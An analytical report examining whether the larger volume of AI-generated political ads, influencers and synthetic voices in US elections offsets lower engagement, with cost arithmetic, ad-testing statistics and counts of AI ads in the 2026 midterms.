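# AI-generated political ads, influencers and voices in elections: does greater volume make up for lower engagement?

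## What the argument says and what it is about

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, speech or video from a written request. Political campaigns in the United States began using it in advertising in 2023, and by the November 2026 midterm elections, which decided control of Congress, it had become an ordinary campaign tool. Outside groups, supporters and people interested in politics only for the income also use it to make political material.

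Researchers and campaign professionals disagree about how AI-generated political content affects voters. One argument is that this content may hold attention less well than human-made content, but there will be so much more of it that its total effect on voters may grow anyway.

### The argument step by step

The argument starts with cost. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026), a report on a meeting of researchers, journalists and technology-company staff at Columbia University, says that generative AI has brought the cost of one more piece of content close to zero. ("Slop" is the common name for mass-produced, low-effort AI material.) The saving matters most to poor campaigns. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, pointed out early on that only rich campaigns could afford staff to put out large numbers of targeted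 ads. Cheap tools that require no coding narrow the gap. The trade magazine Campaigns & Elections expects something similar in television. Its article *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026) says that a campaign that used to build two or three main spots for a whole election cycle can now produce dozens of variations. The article describes what campaigns could do and doesn't count how many ads they made.

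Voters have no more hours in the day than before. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, call reaching people and holding their attention "the main bottleneck", because a message has no effect if nobody sees it, and in an election season each message competes with many others and with entertainment. They were writing about misinformation, but the same limit applies to honest political ads. As the number of messages rises, the average message gets less attention.

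Attention can fall for two reasons. Crowding reduces attention to every item in a feed, including those filmed by human crews, while dislike affects only AI-made items, because some viewers scroll past videos that look synthetic. But lower attention is not certain. Andrew Cuomo's 2025 campaign for mayor of New York used AI to depict him as a subway driver, a stock trader and a window cleaner. His spokesman told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that the campaign wanted the cartoonish look to stand out from conventional commercials. He also said the ad worked, though he had an interest in saying so.

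A campaign gets more total attention only if its output grows by a larger factor than attention per item shrinks. Otherwise, total attention stays the same or falls. Even when total attention rises, it may not win votes, and it can lose them, because some people trust or like a candidate less, or find a message less convincing, once they learn that AI made or delivered it. This loss is called the AI penalty.

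Simon and Altay reject an earlier step in the argument. They argue that more supply changes what people consume only where demand was unmet or supply was limited, and that the internet already holds plenty of low-quality content that nobody notices. This objection is stronger for rumours and partisan stories, which some people look for, than for advertising. Hardly anyone looks for campaign ads, and voters see them because somebody paid to show them.

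### Ads, influencers and voices

An AI-generated political ad is one whose pictures, video, voice or text come wholly or partly from a generative model. A staff member writes a script, types a description of each shot into a video generator such as Google's Veo 3, and edits the usable clips together, often with a synthetic narrator. This replaces actors, a film crew, a set and stock footage. The Republican firm FP1 Strategies made a 30-second game-show parody, "Name That Nancy", for a super PAC (an outside group that may spend without limit on elections) in the South Carolina governor's race. The firm's creative director said in Campaigns & Elections' *'A Parody Tool'* that making the ad took a day.

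Many ads mix old and new methods. In Campaigns & Elections' *An AI-Driven Launch Ad*, the maker of one such ad said it cost about $60,000 for a day of shooting and two days of editing. He thought AI was most useful for stock images and far from ready to replace footage of the candidate. Ad makers have been more willing to use synthetic footage of opponents. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, described an ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Texas, in which a synthetic version of his Democratic rival James Talarico delivers partly reworded versions of his real remarks. Deepfakes are synthetic video, images or audio that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. The Texas Tribune found that Senator John Cornyn, Paxton's opponent in the primary, had posted more cartoonish pictures, which showed Talarico as a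 vampire named "Taxula".

An AI influencer is an online personality with an invented face or voice that posts as if it were a person or presenter. Its maker generates a face, reuses it across pictures, adds a name, a life story and perhaps a synthetic voice, and posts often enough to build a following. The invented person replaces a human presenter or real supporters. A campaign could do all this, but in one well-documented American case the maker was a 22-year-old medical student in India. According to OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026), he used Google's Gemini to create a fictional Trump supporter and earned money from subscriptions and merchandise until the account was banned for fraudulent activity. Weedon and colleagues relay a distinction from the investigative writer Alexios Mantzarlis between slop that pursues a political goal and slop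 that pursues income, and Emily Hart falls in the second group. Other cases are harder to classify. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (2026) described clusters of accounts that share characters, wording and sound effects and whose origin is difficult to trace.

A synthetic voice is computer-generated speech, either a generic voice or a clone of a real person's. Someone types the words and the software speaks them. Cloning takes only about a minute of recorded speech, according to *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, a June 2023 essay by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The synthetic voice replaces a voice artist or spares the candidate from recording. Some ad makers use it only for the rough cuts that clients see before an ad airs, Campaigns & Elections reported, while others reproduce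 the voices of opposing candidates. The man who made the fake Biden phone call of January 2024 said the audio took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

All three forms appeared in campaigns within a few years:

- April 2023: The Republican National Committee released an ad about Joe Biden with the small-print notice "Built entirely with AI imagery", which the University of Illinois News Bureau discussed as a candidate for the first of its kind.
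- July 2023: A group supporting Ron DeSantis ran an ad in Iowa with a synthetic Donald Trump voice, the subject of NPR's *How real is the threat of AI deepfakes in the 2024 election* (2023).
- September 2023: A fake audio recording circulated just before Slovakia's parliamentary election.
- January 2024: Voters in New Hampshire received the fake Biden call.
- November 2024: The US presidential election took place.
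- 2025: Google released Veo 3 and OpenAI released Sora 2, another video generator. In the autumn came Cuomo's ad and one with a synthetic Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, from the National Republican Senatorial Committee.
- March 2026: Texas held its primaries. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on "Jessica Foster", an invented soldier with more than a million Instagram followers.
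- June 2026: A Trump-aligned group bought airtime in Texas for an ad with a singing synthetic Talarico, as FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) reported. A week later came Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026), on attack ads of this type across the country.
- September 2026: Axios reported on Paxton's own Talarico ad.
- November 2026: The midterms took place, after campaigns had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads by the count that Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, passed on.

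### Volume, reach, impressions, engagement and persuasion

If a new café puts up copies of four different posters around town, its *volume* is four, the number of separate items it put out in that period. Its *reach* is the number of people who see a poster at least once. An *impression* is one showing to one person, so a commuter who passes the same poster on five mornings adds five impressions but only one to the reach. *Engagement* is what people visibly do with a poster, such as reading it to the end, photographing it or sending the picture to a friend. The *persuasion effect* is the extra business that the posters cause. To measure it, the café needs to compare people who saw a poster with people who didn't, since some customers would have come in anyway.

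Suppose people share the funniest of the four posters in every group chat in town, mostly with others who already drink coffee at the café. It easily gets the most engagement but brings in no new customers. Another poster gives the address and opening hours. Nobody photographs it, but a few passers-by who had not known about the café walk in.

In politics, the persuasion effect is the change in opinion, vote choice or turnout that exposure causes. Researchers usually express it in percentage points, so a rise in support from 40% to 41% is an effect of one percentage point. Likes and shares are a poor measure of this effect. Simon and Altay observe that people share what fits the views they already hold, so a video with a million likes may have gone mainly to voters who had made up their minds. An ad with no comments may still have reached undecided people who remembered the candidate's name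 but didn't like or share the ad. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that even viewers who recognise an ad as synthetic can come away with bad feelings about the politician in it.

Impressions are no better as a stand-in for votes. Simon and Altay's full paper, *Don't Panic Yet*, cites an eight-month experiment in which Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 ads each. Those roughly 1.3 billion impressions produced a small but statistically significant change in turnout.

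### Paid and organic distribution

Paid distribution means showings that a campaign buys from a broadcaster or platform. Organic distribution means showings that an item gets without payment, through followers, sharing and the platform's ranking. The argument about volume is different for each.

A campaign's budget largely determines how many paid impressions it gets. The Biden and Harris campaigns of 2024 spent more than $140 million on a network of Facebook pages and got more than 5 billion impressions, according to IDJC, a research institute at Syracuse University, or just under three cents per impression. A campaign that makes fifty versions of an ad instead of three spreads the same number of impressions over more versions. Kapoor and Narayanan made the general point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that getting a message into people's feeds costs far more than making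 it, and that generative AI does not reduce the cost of distribution. They were writing about disinformation, but advertisers face the same problem. Mobile Dev Memo's *Distribution and the human attention premium*, an advertising analyst's commentary, predicts that distribution will become the main difficulty once production costs collapse.

Cheap production can still help a campaign that pays for showings, because money not spent on a film crew can buy more of them. The saving is small for a campaign that spends $140 million on showings, but it may be most of the budget for a candidate for county office. A campaign with many versions of an ad can also test them and keep the best, or match each one to an audience. Cheap production also lets some campaigns advertise that otherwise could not. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants described to NOTUS the small campaign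 that lacks a $200,000 production budget but still needs enough digital ads to be seen on all the right platforms.

No budget caps organic impressions, so extra posts can add to them directly. On a platform such as TikTok, a ranking system chooses what each user sees, and Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that the content matters, not who created it. By the middle of 2023, some synthetic videos had tens of millions of views. A campaign that posts a hundred clips has a hundred chances to reach a large audience, even if most of the clips get few views. But weak engagement does more damage here than in a paid campaign, because a ranking system that favours what people react to will show a dull clip to fewer of them. The campaign also loses control over who watches, and viewers may live in another state or be too young to vote. It may not even make the videos. FiftyPlusOne noted that fans, rather than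 the campaign, made many of the AI videos that brought attention to Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. Volume therefore has more potential to make up for lower engagement in organic distribution, but paid ads more reliably reach the voters a campaign wants.

### What each kind of study can show

In a randomised experiment, researchers decide by lot who sees a message and who does not. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in what they saw, so a later difference in their views must come from the message. This is the most direct evidence of persuasion. In a survey experiment, however, respondents see the content as part of a questionnaire, so it does not have to compete for their attention as a real ad does. Such a study can show that an AI-made ad persuades people who watch it, but not whether anyone would have watched it otherwise. A field experiment, such as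 the one by Aggarwal and colleagues, assigns exposure in people's ordinary feeds or on their phones, so its result includes all the people who looked away. It also needs very large numbers of voters, because the effects are so small.

Simon and Altay warn that studies that ask people how persuasive a message seems find much larger effects than studies that measure whether their opinions changed. People rate messages they already agree with highly.

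An observational study records what happened without running an experiment. For example, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) estimates the total detectable AI content that candidates posted across platforms, including unpaid posts. Studies like this are the natural source for data on volume and engagement, but they are weak evidence about causes. If AI-made posts get fewer likes than others, viewers may dislike AI, or campaigns with few followers and little money may use AI the most. The estimated total also leaves out any AI content that the detection method misses.

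A case report describes a single event, usually from a journalist's or an investigator's work. The report of the $1 phone call shows that one person could make such a call in 20 minutes, but not how common such calls are or whether anybody stayed at home because of one. Reporters also probably hear more about clumsy fakes than competent ones, because the cases that reach the press are those somebody noticed. Collecting many cases helps with some of these problems. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed cases from the 2024 elections and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. A collection of that size is good evidence of how people use the technology, but it does not measure how many voters any of the 78 items influenced.

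## The arithmetic: when more content outweighs less attention

The effect of a campaign's content on voters is the product of three numbers:

*total effect = items × impressions per item × effect per impression*

The average effect of an impression, measured in votes, is very small. If a campaign releases 20 videos, each video gets 10,000 impressions, and one impression in 10,000 wins a vote, the videos win 20 votes.

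Suppose switching to AI tools multiplies the campaign's number of items by *v*, the impressions per item by *e* and the effect per impression by *p*. The total effect is then v × e × p times the old one, so it rises only when that product is above 1. A campaign that makes five times as many videos, with half the impressions each and half the effect per impression, increases its total effect by 25%, because 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If it makes only three times as many, the product is 0.75 and the total effect falls by 25%.

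Lost attention can lower this sum in two ways. If a platform's ranking system shows a dull clip to fewer people, e falls. If the platform shows the clip but viewers scroll on after half a second, the impressions still count and p falls instead. The AI penalty also lowers p. If the penalty is so large that the clips put voters off, p is negative and every extra post loses the candidate votes.

The formula is true by definition, but it leaves out three things that matter in a real election. It uses one average for all impressions, although the fortieth showing to the same person probably does less than the first. It includes only each item's own effect, so it misses backlash that spreads, as when an AI clip makes a voter trust the candidate's ordinary ads less. It also assumes the opponent's campaign stays the same, although opponents can buy the same tools.

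### An example with unpaid posts

In an illustrative example, a campaign posts 20 human-made videos in a month and each gets 10,000 views, for a total of 200,000. With AI it posts 200 videos and each gets 1,500 views, for a total of 300,000. Here v is 10 and e is 0.15, so total views are 1.5 times what they were. The campaign breaks even if the effect per view falls by one third. If the effect per view falls by half, the 300,000 views have the effect of 150,000 of the old ones, a quarter less than before.

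Total views also don't show how many different people are watching. At one extreme, the same 10,000 followers saw all 20 of the old videos and the same 1,500 people see all 200 of the new ones, so views have risen by half while reach has fallen by 85%. At the other, every new video reaches a different 1,500 people, and the same 300,000 views come from 300,000 voters.

Most campaigns would probably keep their human-made videos and add AI ones, which can then compete with them for space in the same followers' feeds. Suppose the campaign keeps its 20 videos, adds 200 AI videos with 1,500 views each, and an AI view has half the effect of an ordinary one. The new videos add the equivalent of 150,000 ordinary views. But if competition cuts the views of each human-made video from 10,000 to 2,500, the whole gain disappears.

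### An example with paid ads

A campaign that pays for its showings gains much less. In another illustrative case, a campaign has $1,000,000 for one ad and pays $25 per thousand impressions. If the ad costs $50,000 to make, the remaining $950,000 buys 38.0 million impressions. If AI cuts the production cost to $2,000, the campaign can buy 39.9 million. That is about 5% more impressions, and the gain disappears if each impression is about 4.8% less effective.

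Extra versions only split the same impressions. With 50 ads instead of one, v is 50 and e is 0.021, so their product is still about 1.05.

The gain may be even smaller. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) cites practitioners' estimate that one ad for a competitive Senate race costs $15,000 to produce. If an ad made without AI costs that much, switching to AI gives a million-dollar campaign only 1.3% more impressions.

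The same saving matters far more to a small campaign. In the table, only the total budget changes. The price stays at $25 per thousand impressions, and production cost still falls from $50,000 to $2,000.

| Total budget | Impressions before (millions) | Impressions with AI (millions) | Fall in effect per impression that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 83% |
| $200,000 | 6.0 | 7.9 | 24% |
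| $1,000,000 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 4.8% |
| $10,000,000 | 398.0 | 399.9 | 0.5% |

With $60,000, a candidate can run a far less persuasive AI ad and still have a greater total effect than with the $50,000 ad. A candidate with $40,000 could not have made the $50,000 ad, so any positive effect from an AI ad is a gain. These figures somewhat overstate AI's advantage, since a candidate with so little money could also film a plain video on a phone. Still, cheap production matters most where distribution is free or the budget is tiny.

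### Making many versions and keeping the best

A richer campaign can use cheap production to raise p by making many versions of an ad, testing them on a sample of voters, and putting its media budget behind the version that does best. The gain depends on how much the versions' true effects differ, how many versions the campaign makes, and how accurate the test is.

Hewitt and colleagues have the best evidence on how much ads differ. They analysed all 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020 through Swayable, an ad-testing company, so campaigns could not hide the failures. The experiments covered 617 ads and more than 500,000 respondents. Each respondent watched either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement, such as one on smoking, and then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate.

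Some ads score better than others by luck, so the researchers estimated how much variation chance alone would produce and removed it. What remained was the spread of true effects:

| Elections | Average effect (percentage points) | Standard deviation of true effects (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 2020, below the presidential race | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 |

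(The article's text gives 1.5 for the first spread, which the *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* correct to 1.4.) On average, the standard deviation was 0.51 times the average effect, so an ad that is 50% more effective than average is quite ordinary. The estimate for the 2020 races below the presidential level is the least certain, because the data were not quite enough to rule out that all those ads worked equally well.

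These effects were measured in surveys and, by the conversion factor in the errata, are perhaps 100 times larger than the effect of showing an ad once on television. Only the ratio of 0.51 matters for choosing between versions. That ratio applies to real campaigns if every ad's effect shrinks by the same proportion outside the survey, an assumption Hewitt and colleagues knew of no test for.

They also found that nobody can reliably predict which ads will work best. Research assistants coded the ads for tone, messenger, emotion, production quality and other features that scholars or consultants consider important. Only one of 39 comparisons across the three sets of elections gave a consistent, statistically significant result. Pushier ads improved candidates' favourability in both 2020 sets, but did not reliably win votes. Expensive-looking ads had no consistent advantage, which slightly favours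 cheap production, though all of these ads predate AI video generators.

If nobody can predict which ad will work best, a campaign can make more ads. When ad effects are draws from a normal distribution (the bell curve), the best ad's expected lead over the average depends only on the number of ads and the standard deviation. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a statistics page, puts that lead at about 0.85 standard deviations for the best of 3 ads, 1.54 for 10, 2.51 for 100 and 2.75 for 200. Returns diminish quickly, since going from 10 ads to 100 adds about one standard deviation and going from 100 to 200 adds only about a quarter of one.

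The campaign gets the full lead only if its test identifies the best ad. Tests are noisy, and part of the highest score is often luck. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving an AI system's written instructions by testing successive versions, shows how large this error can be. Its uncorrected results added up to a gain of 29.4%, but after a correction for luck, the noisiest winner kept only 12% of its measured lead.

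The size of the loss depends on the test's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in test scores that comes from real differences between ads. The calculation has three steps:

1. The winner's score is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations of the *test scores* above the mean if there are 10 versions.
2. Test scores vary more than true effects do, because noise adds to the spread. Their standard deviation is the true one divided by the square root of the reliability.
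3. Only part of the winner's lead is real, and that part equals the reliability.

Multiplying these together gives an expected true gain of *lead of the best × true standard deviation × square root of reliability*. A test with a reliability of 0.25 therefore delivers half of what a perfect test would. With a standard deviation of 0.51 times the average effect, the gains over an average ad are these:

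| Versions made | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with a reliability of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 22% |
| 10 | 78% | 39% |
| 100 | 128% | 64% |
| 200 | 140% | 70% |

For a campaign that used to test three human-made ads, the first row is the right comparison. With the noisier test, choosing from 10 versions instead of 3 makes the chosen ad about 15% more effective. If the AI versions have the same relative spread as the human-made ones, they could therefore be about 13% less persuasive on average, and the chosen ad would still be as effective as the one chosen from the three. With 100 versions, they could be about 26% less persuasive.

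That comparison assumes that tests stay equally accurate as versions are added, which requires more respondents, and AI does not reduce what they cost. Hewitt and colleagues put the price of a test at $2.50 per respondent. With 1,000 respondents per version, a campaign pays $25,000 to test 10 versions and $250,000 to test 100. If it instead keeps the total number of respondents fixed, going from 10 versions to 100 leaves each with a tenth as many. If the reliability with 10 versions is 0.5, it drops to 0.09 with 100, and the winner's expected true lead falls from 1.09 standard deviations to 0.76. A campaign can reduce this loss by dropping weak versions early and giving the remaining ones more respondents.

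A campaign could also choose the winner by clicks or watch time instead of surveys, which costs almost nothing on a platform. But then the correlation between clicks and votes won replaces the square root of reliability in the formula. If that correlation were 0.1, the most-clicked of 100 versions would be only about 13% better than average at winning votes.

If a campaign overestimates the effect of its winning ad, its forecast will be too high, but it loses votes only if another ad was better. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection in randomised experiments, separates the error in the winner's estimated effect from "regret", the shortfall of the chosen version against the best one. Regret depends only on which version the campaign picks.

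The arithmetic also assumes that ad effects follow a bell curve and that AI versions vary as much as the ads in the Swayable archive. The first assumption may understate the gain from volume. O'Connor and colleagues (1996), in *The Value of Competition Among Agencies in Developing Ad Campaigns*, revisited an older model in which an advertiser commissions several ads and keeps the best. They found that the effects of consumer product ads were skewed, which strengthened the case for commissioning several. The second assumption probably overstates the gain, because a hundred outputs from one script are likely to differ less than the Swayable ads, which human teams made separately. Halving the spread would halve the gain. Ads within a single Swayable experiment varied nearly as much as ads across the whole archive, with a standard deviation of 1.26 against 1.42 points in 2018, for example, but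 a new narrator or background is a smaller change than a new ad.

Testing ads to find the best one helps rich campaigns more, because a better ad wins more votes when it is shown more often. Hewitt and colleagues simulated Senate campaigns that win one vote for every $200 of advertising without testing. Testing added 1,581 votes for a campaign with $1 million and 15,197, nearly ten times as many, for one with $5 million. The simulated campaigns did best when they spent 10% to 13% of their media budget on making and testing ads. Cheap production would remove the $15,000 cost of each extra ad, helping small campaigns test more, but they would still have less airtime for their best ad.

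### Where the gains run out

The formula treats v and e as separate numbers, but in a crowded feed one affects the other. In an illustrative case, a platform shows each voter 100 posts a day, drawn evenly from a pool of 1,000 that includes 20 from the campaign. The voter sees two of the campaign's posts. If the campaign makes 200 posts and nobody else posts more, the pool grows to 1,180 and the voter sees about 17. Here v is 10 and e is 0.85, so the extra volume far outweighs the lower exposure per post. If everyone else also makes ten times as many posts, the pool grows to 10,000 and the voter sees two of the campaign's posts again. Every campaign is then posting ten times as much for the same share of a fixed amount of attention. Real platforms do not draw posts evenly, so weak posts would lose out sooner.

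Even when a campaign gets extra impressions, repetition lowers their return. Suppose, again for illustration, that the first showing of a message to a voter has an effect of 1 and each further showing has half the effect of the one before. Three showings add up to 1.75 and six to 1.97, so doubling the impressions adds about 13%. In the million-dollar example above, the extra 1.9 million impressions would go mostly to voters who had already seen the ad, and the real gain would be less than 5%. Varied versions might lose their effect more slowly than one repeated ad, which would be a benefit of cheap production that the budget table does not include.

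The opponent's reply can cancel the gain. If two evenly matched candidates both double the effect of their content, the margin between them stays the same. The margin grows if one side's content was already winning more votes. For example, when one side's content wins 6,000 votes and the other's wins 5,000, doubling both turns a lead of 1,000 into a lead of 2,000. Neither side can safely stop on its own, so the volume of content can stay high even if it changes no results.

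The same applies to ad testing. Hewitt and colleagues report that Swayable tested ads in 6 of the 30 closest House races in 2018 and 20 of the 36 closest in 2022, always for the Democratic side. The company, which has an interest in the matter, says in *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* that it ran tests for the overwhelming majority of campaigns in battleground House districts in 2025. If Republicans test as much through other firms, much of the advantage from testing disappears.

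### Does extra supply find an audience?

Simon and Altay's objection that extra supply changes little where demand is already met appears at greater length in an earlier essay, *Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023). The essay cites evidence that the average internet user sees very little misinformation, even though it is plentiful and free. A small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people with low trust in institutions, consumes most of it. Conspiracy theories are available online everywhere, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand explains the difference.

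They add that reliable news organisations can use AI too. Because people see so much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable content to shift the balance towards misinformation.

*A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates how much AI text could save the people behind influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway the public, often through fake accounts. Using reports on Russian operations, Musser assumed wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output of 5 to 25 posts an hour, which gives an average cost of about 44 cents per human-written post. Generating a post with 2023 models cost between 0.05 and 2.4 cents.

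Few operators would post raw output, so Musser modelled a team in which AI drafts posts and a person approves them. If a person can review five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, the team is cheaper roughly when more than one draft in five is usable. Musser did not know the true speed-up, so he tried values between 2 and 10, based partly on studies of programmers who use AI. On average, AI saved money once about 25% of drafts were usable, with a plausible range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, or roughly two thirds of the cost of writing them, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

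Both arguments can be right, because Musser measured what producers save and Simon, Altay and Mercier wrote about what audiences consume. They conflict only if cheaper production leads to more views. Musser's figures suggest that cheaper production hardly matters for popular posts, because writing them was already a small expense. A $0.44 post with 1,500 views costs 29 cents per thousand views, about 1% of the $25 per thousand in the paid example.

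The result is different for posts that few people see. Suppose 10 million comments get 10 views each. Writing them by hand costs $4.4 million, while 100 million paid impressions cost $2.5 million. If AI saves $3 million, writing the comments costs about $1.4 million, which is less than the ads. But this leaves out the cost of maintaining the accounts, which Musser acknowledges is often higher than the cost of writing the posts. He also notes that operators who run large networks risk detection.

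Defenders of the volume argument can reasonably reply that AI also helps with distribution. Musser points out that copied text and clumsy foreign phrasing have often exposed influence operations. A language model avoids most of these mistakes, so it could help accounts last longer and lower the cost of reaching people as well as the cost of writing. AI influencers also help with distribution, because the invented person attracts the following.

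The demand argument is also weaker when two campaigns compete, because one candidate can take a larger share of attention even if the total never grows, as in the feed example. The figure of 20 to 100 times does not apply here either, because it depends on how rare misinformation is compared with reliable news. Two major candidates usually start with comparable audiences, and a modest advantage for one of them could matter in a close race.

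Musser's analysis is limited as a case for volume because he counted posts and dollars but did not model whether the posts would find readers. Operators also may not adopt the cheapest method. Analysts expected a wave of Russian deepfakes years before such material became common, and Musser suspects that ease of use influences propagandists more than capability does. He adds that they can hardly tell whether their posts change anyone's mind, which weakens their incentive to save money on them. In an election campaign, the same uncertainty could increase volume, because there is little reason to hold back an extra post that costs about a cent and that nobody can show is useless.

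## Counts: how much AI-made political content there is

Whether more content can make up for lower engagement depends first on how much more there is. Nobody counts all political content, but researchers have counted paid ads, candidates' websites, posts and emails, and the images that ordinary users share.

### Paid ads in the 2026 midterms

Most published figures on paid AI ads come from one running count, which began with the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). The project tracks political advertising, and its staff look for AI in ads on broadcast television, streaming television and digital platforms. They search for disclosure labels (notices that AI made or altered the content), follow news reports and watch for deepfakes. Human coders also flag ads that look synthetic, and the team confirms those before listing them. AdImpact, a company that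 tracks ad purchases, provides a spending estimate for each ad.

The project published that first count in May, and Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) updated it in September. The October figures cover ads through 11 October. The last column is total spending divided by the number of ads.

| Count published or ending | AI ads | Spending | Ads with a disclosure label | Spending per ad |
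|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 48% | about $600,000 |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 31% | about $490,000 |
| 11 October | 220 | $137 million | 27% | about $620,000 |

Greenwood (2026) reported in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* that the project had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-generated ads in the 2024 cycle.

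Part of the rise since May comes from more thorough searching, because coders had only just begun to look for AI in May and had worked through far more ads by September. Labelled ads are a better guide to the trend, because staff searched for labels from the start. They numbered about 16 in May, 51 in September and 59 in October, so some of the growth was real. Unlabelled ads went from about 17 to 161 over the same months. The falling share of labelled ads doesn't prove that campaigns became less open, because coders were also finding ads that a label search would miss.

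The 2024 figure is less certain because the project described its AI tracking as new in May 2026, so it probably searched the 2024 ads less thoroughly. Still, it would have had to miss tens of millions of dollars' worth of AI-made ads for the two cycles' totals to be similar.

Deck credited the post-election total of $187 million to a report by Loreben Tuquero for Poynter, a journalism institute, and wrote that it was more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. The total is 3,740 times $50,000, so it is probably a later figure from the Wesleyan count.

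Deck also wrote that Republican-affiliated groups accounted for 90% of the ads, but that figure is probably their share of the money. In October, Republicans had 81% of the 220 ads, which left about 42 from everyone else. For those 42 to be only 10% of the list, it would have had to grow to at least 420 ads in about three weeks, even if Republicans sponsored every new one. Republicans already had 88% of the spending in October, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

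### A small share of spending, concentrated in few ads

In late October, AdImpact put all political ad spending at more than $10 billion (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*). The $137 million is about 1.4% of that, and $187 million is under 2%. In May, AI ads were about 1% of a narrower total, the nearly $2 billion that advertisers had spent on races for Congress and governor.

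The press article *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026) gave a much larger share for AI ads, nearly a quarter of midterm ad spending. That would be about $2.5 billion, or 18 times the Wesleyan figure of $137 million. For $137 million to be a quarter of midterm ad spending, the total would have to be about $550 million, roughly what Republicans alone spent on nine Senate races by the end of September.

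The money went to only 220 ads in 34 states, an average of six or seven per state over a whole election cycle. The average ad had about $620,000 behind it, which buys about 25 million impressions at the $25 per thousand used in the earlier examples. Production is a tiny part of a budget that size, so these advertisers probably cared more about speed, or the chance to show an opponent in a scene that never happened, than about lower costs.

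Advertisers in 2026 therefore spent heavily to run a few hundred AI ads, which is quite different from the large numbers of cheap items that the volume argument describes.

Spending is only a rough guide to how often ads ran. Political Wire's *Democrats Get More Bang for Their Ad Buck* (2026) gives AdImpact figures for nine competitive Senate races through September. Republicans spent $563 million on about 290,000 airings, or about $1,900 each, while Democrats spent $375 million on about 250,000, or about $1,500 each. Republicans paid more per airing because they relied more on super PACs, which pay the market price, while stations must by law give candidates their lowest rates. If outside groups also paid for many of the AI ads, the $137 million spent on those ads bought fewer airings than it would have at candidate rates.

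Spending per ad also varied around the $620,000 average. In September, ads without a disclosure label made up 69% of the list but 78% of the spending, so on average an unlabelled ad had about 60% more spent on it than a labelled one.

### Which way the ad count errs

The project calls its figures an undercount, which is almost certainly true of the number of ads. Reporters and coders notice an AI-generated opponent in a Senate race more easily than an AI-generated handshake in an ad for county office. Campaign professionals also use AI far more than the list suggests. Greenwood cites a 2026 survey by the American Association of Political Consultants in which 83% of political professionals used AI tools for work at least once a week, up from 59% a year earlier. Much of that work, such as drafting scripts and analysing data, isn't visible in the finished ads.

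Leaving out cheap local ads lowers the count of AI ads much more than the total spent on them, so AI advertising looks more concentrated than it is. Expensive ads with a few seconds of undetected synthetic footage are few, so missing them mainly lowers the spending total.

The broad definition, however, raises the spending total. Rogelberg notes that the AI in a listed ad can be anything from a replacement for stock footage to a candidate's likeness, and the project counts the spending on the whole ad regardless. So the $137 million is what advertisers paid to show ads containing some AI, and only a small part of it paid for AI itself.

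### What candidates put out themselves

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Sarah Tran and Nic Weber of the University of Washington looked for AI-generated content in candidates' own material. They listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, attorney general and mayor in elections from 2023 to 2025, then collected text and images from campaign websites and X accounts, and text from emails. They could score material from only 7,144 candidates, or 55%, because many had no website or account they could find. The results describe candidates with a visible online presence.

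The researchers checked text with Pangram, a commercial AI detector that scores each passage from 0 (no AI) to 1 (fully AI-generated). They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each image was synthetic. The detectors flagged 7.6% of about 30,000 text samples and 6.1% of about 105,000 images. The rate for text was 8.2% on X, 7.5% on websites and 3.7% in emails.

The researchers combined the two results into one score per campaign, which they call magnitude. It averages the text scores, giving longer passages more weight, with the share of flagged images, and it also runs from 0 to 1. The averages for the races with the most candidates, and for the US House, were:

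| Race | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State house | 0.055 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
| State senate | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.089 |
| US House | 0.015 | 0.062 | 0.135 |
| Mayor | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.062 |

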